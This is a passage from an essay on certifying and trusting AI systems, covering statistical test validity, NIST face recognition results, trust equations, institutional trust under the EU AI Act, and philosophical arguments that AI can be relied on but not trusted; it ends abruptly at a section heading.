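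Denzel and colleagues had trained the program themselves on a public collection of skin images and did not try to build an especially good one. It was right about 73% of the time when the brightness changed slightly, and 67.5% of the time under heavy noise and a large change of brightness together. The 95% confidence interval for the combined case was plus or minus 35 percentage points. That range runs from about a third to slightly more than 100%, which is an impossible accuracy, so the interval is a poor guide for a buyer. The researchers also set no minimum accuracy for the example, so a dermatologist would still not know whether 73% was good enough.

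Forster and colleagues tried the workflow on analyzing skin lesions and spotting vehicles at construction sites, but they do not report issuing any certificates. They found reliability and transparency the easiest qualities to test automatically, and human oversight much harder. They built software that reruns the tests whenever a developer changes the model or its data, which should make repeat assessments cheaper. The scheme does not yet cover fairness or privacy, and large language models will need new requirements.

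A scheme this thorough takes a lot of work. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) applied a similar catalogue, from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, to an open-source program that recognises emotions in faces. They found that the catalogue structured the evaluation well but was cumbersome and slow to use. The program's development team had disbanded, so the researchers relied largely on the documentation it had left behind. In the lemons example, no careful maker could afford a certificate that cost more than €20,000 a year.

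### What makes a test valid

The Swiss example lacked a pass mark, which Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) regard as indispensable in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. They were protesting against a draft of the AI Act that, in their view, required a huge volume of documents but no testable level of quality. Engineers cannot predict how a large neural network will behave from its design. It may handle several inputs correctly yet fail on one that lies between them. Somebody therefore has to measure its behaviour, much as researchers measure a drug's effect in a randomised trial.

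According to Nessler and colleagues, a valid test has three requirements. The tester needs a definition of the application precise enough that an outsider could draw random cases from it. For an X-ray program, it would specify the machine, how patients are positioned and which populations they come from. The tester also needs minimum performance levels, which should be based on an analysis of what could go wrong and how badly. Finally, the test cases must be random, independent and new to everyone who built the system. Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification because once money depends on a test set, information about it will leak into training.

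Proponents of certifying measured performance acknowledge that testing on random cases does not show what a determined attacker could make a system do. A tester can sample the first questions people typically ask a chatbot, but not everything a persistent user might get it to say. Each updated version needs a new test, and many applications need large samples, which make testing expensive.

These three writers had a commercial interest in the subject. Doms worked for TÜV Austria, an inspection and certification company, and the other two for a research centre in Hagenberg and the university in Linz. The three institutions are now partners in a joint venture, TRUSTIFAI. Its press release, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), advertises a testing scheme, TRUSTED AI, with TÜV Austria as the certifier, and tells companies they need not wait for the official standards. The scheme covers robustness,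 secure software development and data protection as well as performance in a defined application. The release says the scheme's developers have used the method in numerous projects but gives no results from them.

A commercial interest doesn't make the statistics wrong, and the principle of testing on unseen data is decades old. The secrecy is a bigger problem. Autischer and colleagues noted in 2025 that TÜV Austria's actual catalogue was not public. Akerlof's argument applies to certificates too, since a buyer who can't see the criteria can't tell a strict certificate from a lax one.

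### Face recognition as a mature example

NIST's tests of face recognition show what measurement can look like after years of practice. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on image collections that it maintains itself (NIST, *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, 2018), so developers have little opportunity to train on the test images. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) used a main set of 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people and included a report card for each algorithm. Developers can now submit new algorithms every three months, and NIST updates the results several times a year.

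In a one-to-one test, like the one at a passport gate, the algorithm scores how similar two photos are. The operator chooses a threshold, and any score at or above it counts as a match. A false match occurs when photos of two different people reach the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two photos of the same person fall below it. A higher threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches, so either error rate means little without the other. NIST therefore fixes the false match rate and reports each algorithm's false non-match rate at that level.

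The figures below come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification* by Neurotechnology, which sells face recognition and competes in NIST's tests. The company took the figures from NIST's results as of 19 October 2026.

| Photos compared | False matches allowed | Best algorithm fails to match | Median algorithm fails to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
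| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

On border photos, the median algorithm makes about 17 times as many of these errors as the best one, a difference buyers couldn't see from brochures alone. The setting matters just as much. The lowest failure rate is one in 500 on mugshots but about one in 30 on pictures from an unattended kiosk, where people often look down or stand partly out of frame.

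NIST also breaks down errors by sex and region of birth. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) covers one-to-many searches, in which an algorithm looks for a face in a large gallery of photos. In one example, the rate of false alarms was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. The gallery contained more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave the algorithm more chances to confuse them, but that would account for only a small part of the gap. Because the make-up of the gallery affects these rates, NIST warns that they do not apply to other galleries.

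NIST sets no pass mark, and it states that naming a product does not imply endorsement. Companies interpret the results themselves. In August 2026, for example, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced a top result under a headline about its leadership in "trusted biometrics". Supporters of certification would probably welcome companies competing to advertise measured accuracy, even if the test did not measure how the police or an airport would use the matches.

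Nessler and colleagues might still object that developers who submit every few months can learn something about the test from their scores. Face recognition is also unusually easy to test, because every pair of photos has a right answer and the US government already holds millions of labelled pictures. No comparable collection exists for deciding which job applicants an employer should have hired.

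### What a pass proves

Suppose a certifier tests the X-ray program on 1,000 scans, drawn at random from the intended kind of patient, and the program classifies 960 correctly. The standard requires 95% accuracy. The program scored 96%, so it seems to have passed. But another 1,000 scans would have given a slightly different score, and the certifier wants to know the accuracy over all such scans. A common formula for the range of plausible values, the Wilson interval, is

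(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the score (0.96), n is the number of scans (1,000) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is an interval from about 94.6% to 97.0%. If certifiers calculated intervals this way in many tests, about 95% of them would contain the true accuracy. This one includes values below 95%, so the test has not yet shown that the program meets the requirement. With 964 correct answers it would have done so. A score of 96% would also have been enough if the certifier had used about 1,825 scans.

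The margin matters because makers can retake the test. A program with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would get 960 or more scans right about one time in twelve. If it took the test five times, with fresh scans each time, it would have roughly a one-in-three chance of reaching 960 at least once. A certifier should therefore publish the number of attempts as well as the final score.

Even if the program makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. A program with failure rate f has a (1 − f)^1,000 chance of a perfect score, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.3%. Over ten million uses, that rate would mean about 30,000 failures. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence, the certifier would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, and somebody would have to establish the right answer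 for every scan.

The uncertainty is greater for small groups. If 50 of the 1,000 scans came from children and the program got 48 of them right, it would again score 96%, but the interval for children would run from about 87% to 99%. Accuracy can also mislead when tumours are rare. If one scan in a hundred shows a tumour, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The certifier therefore has to count missed tumours separately, but a random sample of 1,000 scans would contain only about ten tumours. The certifier can add more tumour cases, as Nessler and colleagues allow, provided it corrects the calculation for them.

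An accurate certificate would therefore be rather long. It might state that version 4.2 of the program, at a given alarm threshold, correctly classified 960 of 1,000 scans that the certifier drew at random from adult patients at twelve named hospitals in 2026. It might add that the program's accuracy on such scans is probably between 94.6% and 97.0%. This is useful to a hospital with similar patients and machines. It does not cover version 4.3, children or a different threshold, and it does not show whether the program would be as accurate in daily work as it was on the test.

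### Combining several qualities into one score

Buyers would prefer a single grade to a page of such statements. Energy Star can use one label because energy use is one quantity, but trustworthiness has several parts, and improving one can make another worse. The face recognition system, for example, gives more false alarms for some groups than for others, and its operator would have to give up some accuracy or privacy to make it fairer. The operator could raise the threshold for everybody until the rate was low enough for the worst-affected group, but the system would then fail to recognise more people in every group. The alternative is to set a separate threshold for each group, which would require finding out the sex and ethnicity of everyone who walked past the camera.

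Any overall score needs weights for these qualities, and the weights can determine which system scores highest. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, showed this with published results for language models on eight qualities. The table shows four of the eight for two models from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. Higher scores are better. Steinle multiplied each score by its weight and added the results to get a total.

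| | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxic text | 41.0 | 80.0 |
| Privacy | 66.1 | 97.4 |
| Machine ethics | 76.6 | 40.6 |
| Coping with unfamiliar inputs | 87.6 | 75.7 |
| **Total, with 60% of the weight on three kinds of robustness** | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| **Total, with 30% of the weight on avoiding toxic text** | 63.6 | 75.8 |

Both sets of weights are reasonable. A bank that expects attacks might choose the first, and a school might prefer the second. More testing can't settle which is right, because the disagreement is about what matters. Equal weighting is also a value judgement, because it makes a point of privacy worth as much as a point of accuracy.

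Steinle's own solution is to draw many sets of weights at random, favouring the user's priorities, and score each model by how often it comes first. This helps a buyer who is unsure which weights to use, but it would be awkward for a certificate because a model's score depends on its competitors and could fall when a new competitor came out.

A single score would tend to favour the qualities that are easiest to measure, because some qualities have hardly any metrics to combine. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 63 publications and found well-developed metrics for fairness but much less for the EU's other six principles, such as accountability and human oversight. Forster and colleagues point out that even for fairness, no metric is universally accepted.

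A certifier could instead set a minimum for each quality and publish the results separately. LEED lets a building offset a mediocre water score with a good energy score. That is reasonable for an office block, but few patients would accept missed tumours in exchange for excellent privacy. Setting minimums also involves value judgements, and someone must be accountable for them, but the hospital can still decide how much to value further accuracy, fairness or privacy.

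## The case that trust is social and rests on institutions

A certifier can measure how well an X-ray program performs without involving patients, but those measurements don't show whether patients will trust it. Patients bring their own priorities and experience, and many care more about who runs a system than about its error rate. Some social scientists and legal scholars conclude that the public's trust comes mainly from institutions, and that better measurements of AI will do little for trust unless somebody with power acts on them. NIST took a different approach in a draft published in 2021, which quantified the user's trust itself.

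### An equation for trust

Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft report for NIST, pointed out that a system can meet all its technical requirements without winning its users' trust. They wrote trust as a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the user (u), the system (s) and the context (a):

T(u, s, a) = UTP(u) × PST(u, s, a)

UTP, or "user trust potential", is how inclined a person is to trust AI at all. It may vary with personality, culture, age, gender, technical skill and experience of other AI systems. PST, or "perceived system trustworthiness", is how trustworthy this system seems to this person in this context. It has two parts of its own:

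PST = UX × PTT

UX stands for user experience, mainly how easy and satisfying the system is to use. PTT is "perceived technical trustworthiness", which adds up the user's judgements of nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. For each characteristic c, the user's judgement is a weight multiplied by a score:

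PTT = sum of (p × s) over the nine characteristics

The weight p, called pertinence, is how much the characteristic matters to the user in this context, and the nine weights add up to 1. The score s, called sufficiency, is how good the system's measured value seems given the risk. Stanton and Jensen calculate it by dividing the measured value by the risk.

Suppose a health app has a sufficiency of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for privacy, and has two users who care only about those two properties. One mainly wants correct answers and weights accuracy and privacy 80/20. The other is hiding an illness from her employer and weights them 20/80.

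- First user: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80
- Second user: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50

Both users have the same app, and neither has made a mistake. A certifier could measure the app's accuracy and privacy but would have to ask the users what they care about to work out either total. The users' weights change how far they trust a single product, whereas Steinle's changed which language model came first.

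Stanton and Jensen's own example compares a doctor who uses a diagnostic system in a critical care unit with a student who uses a program that picks music. Both systems are 90% accurate. The risk is 10 out of 10 for the doctor and 2 out of 10 for the student, so the sufficiency of that accuracy is 0.09 for her and 0.45 for him. After weighting, accuracy adds about 0.012 to the doctor's total and 0.092 to the student's, or roughly seven times as much. (The draft has a slip in the division and gives the doctor 0.011.)

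The example also shows that, because the formula divides by risk, even a perfect diagnostic system could score no more than 0.1 with this doctor. A different scale would fix that, and Stanton and Jensen stressed that the formula was only illustrative. Their open research questions include how to measure pertinence, sufficiency and risk.

Adding up the weighted scores is harder to defend. The doctor ranks accountability among her three most important characteristics because she will have to take responsibility for the diagnosis, and the system scores 0% on it. But accountability carries only about 15% of the weight, so good scores elsewhere can make up for the zero. A real doctor might well refuse to use such a system.

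NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023 and gave no reason in the notice. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published later that month, has no equation for trust.

### What the equation could and could not absorb

Os Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, had attacked NIST's draft in *Standard Evasions*, published in Real Life. Keyes's general complaint was that NIST wanted to measure whether people trust AI without asking whether the AI deserves it. If distrust is only a matter of users' perceptions, the obvious remedy is to change them. The complaint is a little unfair to Stanton and Jensen, who meant their work to complement other research on trustworthiness. But an agency that set out to raise user trust could succeed through advertising alone.

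Keyes also objected that the model has only two parties, a user and a system. Amazon's Alexa plays music and makes shopping lists for its owner, but it also collects data for Amazon. A person deciding whether to trust it has to think about Amazon, and perhaps about the programmers and marketers who decided what it would do. Extra terms in the equation could account for much of this. Stanton and Jensen had reviewed Mayer's account of trust, but none of their nine characteristics covers whether the company means well. A researcher could add that characteristic and survey users about it.

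Another objection is that many people have no choice about using a system. An employer may install software that tracks how fast people work and fire those who fall behind. Keyes wrote that its users may be "not trusting but trapped". The equation can still work for a trapped worker because it describes trust rather than use, so she might score 0.1 and still use the software every day. It works much less well for people who are not users. A patient whose scan goes through the X-ray program has no user experience to rate, and if she doesn't know that the program exists, she has no perceptions of its security or accuracy either.

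Keyes's best objection is that people can distrust a system because it works. Keyes, Cami Rincón and Corinne Cath-Speth had interviewed trans people about voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. The interviewees expected the assistants to work, but worried about what Amazon and Apple wanted from them. Some of that worry would appear in the equation as a low privacy score. The tracking software is a clearer case, since a worker may fear it more as it counts her pauses more accurately. But in the equation, better accuracy can never lower trust, because every weight is zero or positive.

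The weights could be negative, but the total would then mix up whether the software will count the pauses correctly with whether the worker's employer should be counting them. She may be quite sure of the first, but measuring how well a system does its task cannot settle the second. A certificate for accurate tracking might make her trust her employer less.

Keyes concluded that trust is ultimately political and that NIST was the wrong body to define it. The essay calls for "public and democratic accountability" but doesn't describe the institutions that would provide it.

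### Trust in institutions

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) describes what such institutions would need. It focuses on the public, meaning ordinary people without much technical knowledge. Most of these people are "subject to AI" that a bank, an employer or a hospital has adopted, rather than choosing it themselves as they might choose a gadget.

This is a problem for the usual account of how trust forms, in which a person judges a system's qualities, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts. The patient can't judge the X-ray program, and nobody may have told her about the risk. She also has little opportunity to act, since refusing the program could mean refusing the scan. Even a patient with a computer science degree wouldn't have time to assess every AI system that affected her.

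The lemons argument for certification applies more to buyers than to the public. Hospital managers can refuse to buy a bad program, so a certificate may improve what they buy. Patients who distrust the program put little pressure on its maker because they aren't the ones buying it.

Hardly anyone checks a pharmacist's qualifications or a lift's cables before depending on them. People assume that somebody else has the job of checking and can punish those who cut corners. Knowles and Richards think the public can only relate to AI in a similar way, as an institution. By this they mean the wider system of rules that AI companies work under, together with the people and resources that enforce those rules, rather than the companies themselves.

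To explain why people trust such a system, they use structuration theory, which the British sociologist Anthony Giddens developed. Giddens held that social structures shape what people do, and that people keep those structures in existence by acting on them. A red light makes drivers stop, for example, but it would soon mean very little if drivers ignored it and the police never fined them. He distinguished three dimensions of structure:

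| | Meaning | In medicine | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signification** | Signs that people know how to read | A white coat marks a doctor | An agreed idea of what "trustworthy" means and what counts as evidence of it |
| **Legitimation** | Norms, with visible penalties for breaking them | A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise | Known cases in which an authority stopped a harmful system |
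| **Domination** | Power over resources and other people | A medical regulator can demand records | Auditors who can inspect a system and enforce their decision |

Knowles and Richards argue that trust grows when people see these dimensions working together. A label means little if nobody can take it away from a company that cheats. A regulator with plenty of power but no agreed idea of fairness will probably treat similar companies differently. In 2021, Knowles and Richards found that companies and governments had produced an "avalanche" of ethical principles and some useful ways to document AI systems, but that there was little power to enforce any of it. The EU has since passed the AI Act, which is meant to supply some of that power.

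The public rarely sees a whole institution, so it judges the institution by how representatives such as doctors, inspectors or company spokespeople behave. Sociologists call this behaviour "facework" when it connects a representative to the institution's rules and powers. A regulator does useful facework when it announces that it has found a harmful system and had it withdrawn. A company can do facework by displaying a certificate, especially if it explains how rigorous the certifier was. Knowles and Richards expect trust to suffer when companies certify themselves, hide their failures or boast about what AI will one day do.

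Knowles and Richards even count public explanations of how an AI system works as bad facework, although many researchers assume that people will trust AI more once they understand it. A hospital that hands patients a leaflet about neural networks, for example, may suggest that patients are supposed to check the program themselves. Knowles and Richards argue that people need "the sanction of authority provided by suitably expert auditors". "Sanction" can mean either approval or punishment, and their theory requires both, because an auditor's approval is worth little if the auditor can't punish anyone.

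Technical facts are still important in this theory, but their main readers are auditors. Auditors need documents describing how a developer built and tested a system, and a standard set of statistics for qualities such as fairness. Knowles and Richards also want something like case law, a record of past decisions about particular systems that later auditors could follow. They would accept certification as part of this if it represented a genuine audit.

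People who see trust as social and institutional give less weight to tests of a single component. Job applicants, for example, care about the hiring process as a whole. That process could be fair even with a biased CV-sorting program, if staff knew about the bias and corrected for it. An employer can also use an accurate program in an unfair process.

The argument that trust rests on institutions explains why a patient might reasonably trust a program she has never heard of. It fits the radiologist less well, because she works with the program every day and has to know when to overrule it. For that she needs error rates for patients like hers, however active the regulator is.

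The argument is also theoretical, since Knowles and Richards present no survey or experiment to support their claim that people distrust AI because they see no effective regulation. They mention other influences, including old stories about machines that escape human control, exaggerated marketing and the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Visible enforcement may not reassure people, either. When a regulator announces that it has withdrawn a harmful program, patients learn that the regulator is active, but also that hospitals were using a harmful program. Stanton and Jensen had noted a related problem, citing legal research that rules can make people suspect a company would behave badly without them.

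People can over-trust institutions as well as machines. An authority with an impressive name but only three inspectors could reassure the public for years without deserving anyone's trust.

Knowles and Richards returned to the subject in *ACM Techbrief: Trusted AI* (2024), a short policy paper for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals. They observed that researchers had invested heavily in metrics and documentation to make AI trustworthy, but had studied the effects on trust only in limited experiments. According to the ACM (2024) announcement, they want policymakers to test whether these measures promote trust. That demand is sensible and applies equally to the regulatory measures they had recommended in 2021.

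Knowles and Richards also regard distrust as useful information. If applicants from one ethnic group distrusted a CV-sorting program much more than others did, they would first find out what those applicants had experienced, since the group may have noticed a harm that the developer and the regulator missed. An official who wanted more people to use AI might instead respond with an information campaign.

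### "Trustworthy" as "of acceptable risk"

The AI Act might look like the enforcement system that Knowles and Richards wanted. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, doubted that it would produce the trust its sponsors hoped for. These three scholars at the Oxford Internet Institute were writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, with a focus on AI in public services. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

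1. The Commission wants people to use more AI, and sees a lack of trust as a main obstacle.
2. It therefore wants high-risk systems to be trustworthy, and requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses them.
3. The law bans systems with unacceptable risks and allows high-risk systems whose remaining risks are acceptable. In effect, a system counts as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable.
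4. Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgement, and the law leaves most of these judgements to developers, who profit from selling the system.
5. Citizens' trust depends on more than this, including their trust in the institutions involved and the way a system treats people over time.
6. A system can therefore pass as trustworthy before it reaches the market without giving citizens good reason to trust it, and without winning their trust.

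Much of the argument depends on the third step, which oversimplifies. The final Act kept the test of acceptable risk in Article 9, but it also requires human oversight, record-keeping and transparency. A provider whose system posed acceptable risks would still break the law if it kept no records. Laux and colleagues claim only that the proposal conflates the two ideas at "several critical junctures", which is easier to defend.

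*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) supports the fourth step. It describes decisions about acceptable risks to human rights as social and political as well as technical. The Commission had proposed that providers reduce risks as far as possible. Someone would still have to decide when to stop, although the wording seems to avoid the question of how much risk is worth which benefit. The European Parliament's version was more open about weighing costs against benefits and about who was qualified to do it, and the paper concludes that this openness makes it more likely to promote trust. A patient could at least find out who had decided that missing one tumour in twenty was tolerable, and challenge the decision.

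On the fifth step, research on other technologies has found that people who trust the authorities in charge of a risk also tend to find the risk acceptable, but it is less clear which causes which. If trust in the authorities comes first, the AI Act will reassure only those who already trust the people enforcing it. If people first decide that a technology is acceptable and then extend trust to its regulators, the results of AI in daily life will matter more than the law.

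Laux and colleagues also reviewed the research on AI and trust in the public sector. They found 541 papers and kept 71, of which 33 were empirical. Only nine of the 33 treated citizens' trust as an outcome and involved public institutions. According to the review, none of the 33 had participants from the EU. The Commission therefore had little direct evidence about the people whose trust it was trying to build.

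The studies suggest that trust depends on the task. In Japan, people trusted a government chatbot for parental support less than one for sorting waste, probably because parents want tact and judgement as well as facts. Both chatbots might fall outside the Act's high-risk category, in which case nearly the same rules would apply to both. In one American experiment, people gave more weight to an algorithm's forecasts than to human experts' forecasts. In another, participants trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were less willing to take a case to a court that used an algorithm.

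People also tend to trust a service more when they hear that a human remains involved, as a second Japanese study found for care plans that staff prepared with the help of AI. But Laux and colleagues warn that this assurance may work even if the human has little or no influence on the decision. A hospital could then raise patients' trust by having a doctor approve every result without checking it. Openness is not a sure remedy either, since the public seems to have become more suspicious of the scientists when Britain began publishing annual reports on animal experiments.

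Members of groups that have suffered discrimination may reasonably distrust credentials that satisfy everyone else, because those credentials didn't protect them before. Laux and colleagues think citizens need independent bodies to examine AI on their behalf and hold its makers to account. They suspect that a developer's willingness to let outsiders examine its system may impress laypeople more than any technical judgement about risk does.

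### Displaced trust

Mehmet Unver takes the criticism further in an essay on "displaced trust" in *Technology and (Dis)Trust* (Bogucki, Fedorczyk and colleagues, 2025). He argues that the AI Act turns trust into compliance, so that regulators focus on whether companies have met the requirements and lose sight of whether people trust the result. He distinguishes "engineered" trust, which designers and regulators try to build in, from "experienced" trust, which people actually have. Someone may find a system reliable and still feel alienated by it. Unver proposes giving the public a larger part in overseeing AI.

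The distinction is useful, but the displacement is a prediction, because most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems have not started and nobody can yet have measured how compliance with them affects trust. The two kinds of trust may also grow together if compliance prevents scandals. Public participation would have to be shown to work as well, since people who attend a consultation and then see the government ignore them may trust it less than before.

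Unver identifies a real confusion about what "trust" refers to. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out that the expert guidelines that preceded the Act assume people can trust an AI system itself. But a citizen who dislikes an automated benefits office may be thinking of the minister who introduced it, in which case more accurate software would not change the citizen's mind.

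Practitioners make a similar point. RAi UK, which coordinates academic work on responsible AI in Britain, drew on earlier research programmes and a workshop with researchers, officials and companies for *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It reports that people who use public services look mainly to the public body, and expect it to take full responsibility even if a private supplier built the technology. So if the X-ray program fails, patients will probably blame the hospital, even when the supplier has a certificate.

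RAi UK notes that trust is hard to measure directly, so organisations tend to track substitutes such as complaints, user engagement or confidence in audits. These can mislead badly. For example, every patient in a hospital might "engage" with the X-ray program only because every scan goes through it. RAi UK also says that certified compliance with technical standards helps to build consumer confidence, though its effect varies between settings. This gives certification a larger role than Unver's account would suggest.

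### Grounds for trust, and rules to enforce

Defenders of standards can accept much of this. The ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness doesn't require anyone to trust the system. On this view, standards are meant to give people grounds for trust, not to produce it, and people remain free to ignore those grounds. Laux and colleagues themselves supply part of this defence when they observe that nobody can command trust, but a government can enforce trustworthiness through contracts, or through audits backed by penalties. Trust may then follow if people notice the improvement.

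This defence works better for the committees that write standards than for the governments that ask for them. A politician who has promised AI that people can trust can't fall back on the narrower claim when the public stays wary.

Enforcement gives defenders a better argument. An authority can't fine a company for lacking benevolence, but it can act if a maker declares that its X-ray program misses at most 5% of tumours and an inspector finds that it missed 100 out of 1,000 in the kind of patients it was meant for. Without a declared figure and an agreed test, the maker could reply that missing 100 was a good result for such difficult scans, and a court would struggle to show otherwise. Knowles and Richards want standard statistics and documents for much the same reason, since their theory needs authorities with power and those authorities need something to measure.

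Chiara Toscano, writing in the same book as Unver, argues that law should start from distrust. It should assume that the companies that supply and use AI may abuse their position, and require them to show otherwise. Her examples of how this legal distrust can turn into public trust include certificates, technical standards and independent audits. Factory owners accept safety inspections on similar terms, usually without taking offence.

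Some scholars read the AI Act in this more favourable way. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022), a paper on human-computer interaction, agrees that the Act treats trustworthiness as the management of risk. But because companies must manage those risks under the authority of law, the paper argues that the Act has more in common with the social institutions that support trust than critics acknowledge. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* presents the Act as a division of labour. Public authorities oversee the conditions for using the CE marking, which shows that a product conforms to EU rules, so a buyer who sees the mark can depend on the product without investigating it.

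In Giddens's terms, the CE marking would then be the sign, the Act's requirements the norms, and the authorities' fines the power behind both. This design is close to what Knowles and Richards asked for, but the power is the least finished part because member states have been slow to set up their authorities. For most of the listed high-risk uses, makers will check their own systems and apply the mark themselves, so people would be trusting the authorities to catch those who misuse it.

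Even a well-funded authority could enforce only what the rules cover. A standard for work-tracking software might limit how often it miscounts a worker's pauses, and an inspector could check that the software stayed within the limit. But the worker objected to having her pauses counted at all, and she would have to take that up with her employer, her union or her member of parliament.

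## The case that AI can be relied on but not trusted

Knowles and Richards think the public's trust belongs mainly with the institutions around AI. Several philosophers go further and argue that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it in the ordinary sense of the word, however well it performs and however strictly regulators watch its maker. If they are right, the term "trustworthy AI" is a mistake, and certifiers who use it are claiming a quality that no machine has.

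### Betrayal and disappointment

Much of the argument goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust". Baier held that trust always involves reliance, but specifically reliance on another's "good will toward one, as distinct from their dependable habits" (quoted in Hatherley, 2020, *Limits of trust in medical AI*). On this view, relying on someone who behaves well only out of fear isn't trust either.

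Hatherley illustrates the difference between reliance and trust with a burglar. Stan has watched Jane leave home at nine every Monday for a month and plans to break in next Monday, relying on her to keep to her routine. Brendan, whose chronic pain has got worse, relies on Dr Smith, who has looked after him for 15 years. Both men expect a woman to do something and will be worse off if she doesn't, but only Brendan trusts the woman he relies on. Brendan could reasonably feel betrayed if Dr Smith stopped caring whether he was in pain, whereas Jane wouldn't wrong Stan by staying at home with a cold.

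Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies the same test to objects and animals. People may be disappointed when a lift is out of order or a dog tears up the sofa, but it would be odd to accuse either of betrayal. Ryan then sorts theories of trust into three families and asks whether AI could satisfy each. His answers for the X-ray program would be as follows.

| Account of trust | What the trusting person expects | Could the X-ray program qualify? |
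|---|---|---|
| **Rational** | The other party will probably do the job, judging by its record | Yes |
| **Affective** | The other party will act out of goodwill towards me | No, because it cares about nobody |
| **Normative** | The other party ought to do the job, and is to blame if it doesn't | No, because it can't bear responsibility |

Ryan rejects the rational account of trust because he thinks it describes only reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The employer's record is spotless, so a theory based only on records would imply that the women should trust him. Most people would say that the women can rely on him for now, but that this is different from trusting him.

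Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, disagree with the argument but state it clearly:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or honours moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

Few people would dispute the second premise for a program that reads X-rays, but it is less obvious to someone who chats every evening with a program that seems to care. Ryan, writing about systems with narrow tasks, called a machine's displays of emotion pre-defined responses. That describes today's chatbots poorly, but it doesn't follow that they feel anything. Most of the dispute is about the first premise, because it applies a theory of trust between people to everything else.

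Zanotti and colleagues point out that the argument does not imply that AI is untrustworthy. Calling a program trustworthy or untrustworthy would be like giving a number a colour. The philosophers Romaric Jannel and Jonathan Tallant use "trustability" for the prior question of whether something is the kind of thing that people can trust. A con man is trustable but untrustworthy, while a thermometer isn't trustable and so is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. This matters for certification because a test can show improvement only in degree. If the X-ray program's accuracy rose from 95% to 99.9%, hospitals would have a much better reason to rely on it, but on this view it would be no closer to being trustable.

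### Who answers for the machine

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of the 52 experts behind the EU's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI. Within days of their publication, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)". He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject, according to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, but he suspected that such talk was mainly about developing future markets.

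Metzinger added that good, robust AI will make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically. For example, an honest certificate of accuracy could help a bullying employer choose the best software for counting workers' pauses.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, thinks people should not need to trust AI. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, describes trust as a relationship between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. With a machine, she argues, engineers can find out how likely it is to perform its task, and courts can hold the people behind it to account. She does not accept complexity as an excuse, because investigators can use accounts and logs to work out which bank employee did what, even though employees' brains are far more inscrutable than any software. She opposes giving AI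 systems legal personality because a company could use one as "the ultimate shell company" to escape its obligations.

Bryson's claim about knowing how a system will perform suits the X-ray program better than a general-purpose chatbot, whose users keep giving it new tasks. But her practical demands don't depend on this claim. Although she denies that anyone can trust AI, she wants evidence about its developers. They should record who wrote which code, when and why, document their tests, and monitor the software in use. They should be liable for damage unless they can prove they took this care.

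Ryan shares her concern about responsibility. He argues that calling AI trustworthy raises the status of the product and lets the people behind it avoid responsibility for what it does. He writes that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision. He is surely right about the carmaker, but he gives no evidence that the word "trustworthy" leads anyone to excuse the maker. The AI Act grew out of the trustworthy-AI guidelines and still places most of its duties on providers. A certificate might do more harm than the word alone, since a company can present it after an accident as proof that the fault lay elsewhere.

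Hatherley worries more about doctors. If AI becomes better at diagnosis than they are, they will have a duty to defer to it, and Brendan will depend on a judgement that isn't Dr Smith's. He fears this will make the relationship shallower. It might, but patients already accept that a laboratory analyses their blood, and Dr Smith could show goodwill by knowing when to defer and when to ask for another test. Hatherley also limits his argument to trust between individuals, so it doesn't rule out patients trusting a hospital.

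### Trust without goodwill

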